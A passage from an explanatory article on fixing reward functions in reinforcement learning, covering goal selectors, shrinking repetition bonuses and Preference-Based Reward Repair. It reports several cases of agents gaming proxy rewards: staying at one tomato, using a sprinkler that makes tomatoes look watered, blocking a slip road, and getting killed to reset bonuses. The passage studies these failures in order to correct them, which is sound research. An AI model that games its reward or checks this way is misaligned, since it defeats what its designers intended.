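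Bad advice can still waste a lot of time. If α is 1 and the selector puts a dead end at a distance of 1 and the correct route at 6, the agent visits the dead end about 148 times for each visit to the route. HuGE also needs a goal that the trainer can describe as a state, such as holding the key. It has no obvious way to represent an aim such as scoring as many points as possible.

In the original experiments, each attempt began from a fixed position, so the real robot needed a mechanism to reset its surroundings. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement in a successor called GEAR, described in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. Their robot alternates between trying to reach the goal and trying to return to the start. Without resets, the robot may be somewhere from which it doesn't know how to reach the most promising breadcrumb,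 so GEAR considers only states that the robot's recordings show it can probably reach from where it is. If there are none, the robot explores at random. The researchers report that the robot learned tasks in simulation and in the real world, with occasional comparisons from online workers.

### Bonuses that shrink with repetition

If a trainer does want to pay for climbing, she can pay less each time. Let the bonus for the *n*th climb be

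$$b_n = \frac{b}{n^p}$$

where *b* is the first bonus and *p* sets how fast the bonuses shrink. Motif, the NetHack agent that learned from a language model's preferences, used a *p* of 3.

In the earlier ladder example, another climb was worthwhile only if its bonus exceeded 0.166. If the bonus stays at 0.8, the explorer remains on the ladder forever. If it starts at 0.8 and shrinks, he leaves as soon as the next bonus falls below 0.166.

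| Exponent *p* | Climbs before he leaves for the key |
|---|---|
| 0 (constant bonus) | He never leaves |
| 1/2 | 23 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |

This remedy would free the agent on the ladder with almost no human effort, but it makes the reward depend on history. Standard algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next reward, and the game's picture doesn't show how often the explorer has climbed. An agent that can't see the count can only learn the average bonus. If *p* is 1, the count restarts with every episode, and the explorer climbs ten times per episode, the average bonus is 0.23. Another climb then looks worthwhile, although the bonus for the tenth was only 0.08. The trainer can solve this by adding the count to the agent's input.

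Resetting the counts creates another problem. If play continues from one game to the next, as it did in the Atari study, an agent can restore its bonuses by ending the game, for instance by getting the explorer killed. If the counts never reset, the bonus eventually disappears even for an agent that still needs it. The trainer must also decide what counts as a repetition. If the definition is too narrow, every slightly different screen counts as new. If it is too broad, the agent is no longer rewarded for useful repetition, such as healing after each battle in Pokémon Red.

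A reward model may also fail to learn that repeating a behaviour should be rewarded less. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), an agent has 100 steps to water all the tomatoes on a small grid. The true reward function rewards only the first visit to each tomato. A standard reward model was trained with 1,800 synthetic labels comparing pairs of attempts, and in many pairs the attempt that visited more tomatoes was better. The model learned to reward every entry into a tomato's cell, and the agent stayed at a single tomato.

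### Repairing a reward with comparisons

The main proposal in that paper is to start from a reward that a person has written and use preferences to correct its mistakes. The method is called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). Besides the written reward, it needs a *reference policy*, which is another way of behaving to compare the agent with. This can be mediocre, such as a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

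1. An agent trains on the current version of the reward.
2. The system records attempts by this agent and by the reference policy.
3. A person compares the agent's attempts with the reference policy's attempts and says which are better.
4. A neural network learns a *correction term* from these judgements, and the system adds it to the written reward.

The corrected reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* with action *a* is

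$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the written reward and *g* is the correction. The network could satisfy the preferences in many ways, so the researchers add two penalties to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

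Here $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the person's choices, and *g*(τ) is the total correction over an attempt τ. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and the penalty on them discourages unnecessary changes. $D^-$ contains the other pairs, for which the penalty applies only to the better attempt. The network therefore tends to lower the worse attempt's reward instead of raising the better attempt's reward. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

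On the ladder, suppose the written reward gives 10 for the key and 0.5 for each climb. In a game of 100 steps, the trapped explorer climbs 50 times and earns 25, ignoring discounting. A reference policy that climbs once and takes the key earns 10.5. The person prefers the reference attempt, so the written reward ranks the two attempts in the wrong order. Raising the reward for the key by 14.7 would put the reference attempt slightly ahead, but for a penalty of about 216 before weighting. Lowering the reward for a climb by 0.3 would have the same effect for a penalty of 0.09. The trapped explorer would then earn 10 and the reference policy 10.2. The new climbing bonus of 0.2 is also below the earlier threshold of 0.262 for a game of this length, so fetching the key at once now earns more than climbing until time runs out.

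This comparison avoids a weakness of labelling short clips, because a person who watches a whole attempt can see that the explorer climbed 50 times and never took the key.

The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks in which a plausible written reward led to bad behaviour.

| Task | What the agent did under the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | 6,241 |
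| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Controlling self-driving cars on a motorway | Blocked the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway stayed fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Stayed at a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered | 361 |

None of these is a clear reward trap, though the sprinkler comes close. PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative in all four tasks by the end of training. After two rounds it was already well ahead in three, and in the traffic task it matched a method that learned the reward from preferences alone. The results are averages over three runs, and a program supplied all the labels.

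Without the two penalties, performance was lower and less stable. In the tomato task, the reference policy visited only three tomatoes. Without the penalties, the network raised the reward for what the reference policy did, and the agent then went to the same places and ignored the other tomatoes.

Agents trained from scratch on the repaired rewards also came close to the best performance in the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks. However, performance in the insulin task got worse with much longer training. The researchers recommend training new agents for about as long as the agents used during the repair were trained.

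Synthetic labels make it hard to judge how much time a person would need. At the Atari study's rate of 750 labels an hour, 361 comparisons would take about half an hour and 6,241 more than eight hours, and whole attempts take longer to watch than short clips. But the 361 comparisons involve only 38 attempts, 19 from each policy, so a person who ranked all 38 would provide every comparison.

In theory, given unlimited data and error-free judgements of how well each attempt was played, PBRR eventually produces an agent at least as good as the reference policy. That is a weak guarantee if the reference policy never reaches the key. In the experiments, even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one. But in Montezuma's Revenge, such a policy would almost never take the key, so a person would mostly be comparing attempts that scored no points. They could still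 prefer aimless wandering to endless climbing, which would lower the reward for the ladder, but the agent would then have to find the key by itself.

Repair can also stop too soon. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example in which the corrected reward leads the agent to a better state than the reference policy reaches, but not to the best one. The person agrees with every ranking under the corrected reward, so the correction stops changing. The full version of PBRR can compare other policies in such cases, but the experiments used a simpler version that cannot.

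### Asking annotators a different question

Trainers can also change the instructions they give annotators. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to make people's choices better match the preference model that a learning method assumes: showing them the quantities the model uses, training them to apply it, and rewording the question. All three had a significant effect.

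For Montezuma's Revenge, researchers could instruct annotators to count only keys, doors and other sources of points, and to call a tie when neither clip contains any. The labels would then closely resemble the synthetic ones, and the reward for standing on the rung would fall to zero. This adds no labelling time, but annotators who follow the rule can no longer tell the agent that the ladder leads somewhere useful.

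If the learning method assumes that people judge decisions, researchers could instruct annotators to choose the clip with fewer wasted moves. Those who know the game well could then reward the climb without rewarding time spent on the rung.

Torne and colleagues instead asked people a question they could answer without changing how they judge. Annotators watched a video of a successful attempt, then chose which of two pictures showed the task closer to completion, or answered "I don't know". The goal selector uses these answers to measure progress, which is what the annotators were asked to judge.

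A trainer can also choose comparisons for which the annotator's way of judging matters less. If two attempts begin and end in the same state and actions have predictable results, the attempt with more reward is also the one with better decisions. This is partly why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole attempts instead of short clips. But a judgement on a whole attempt doesn't identify which steps made it better or worse, and they suspect that this made their results noisier.
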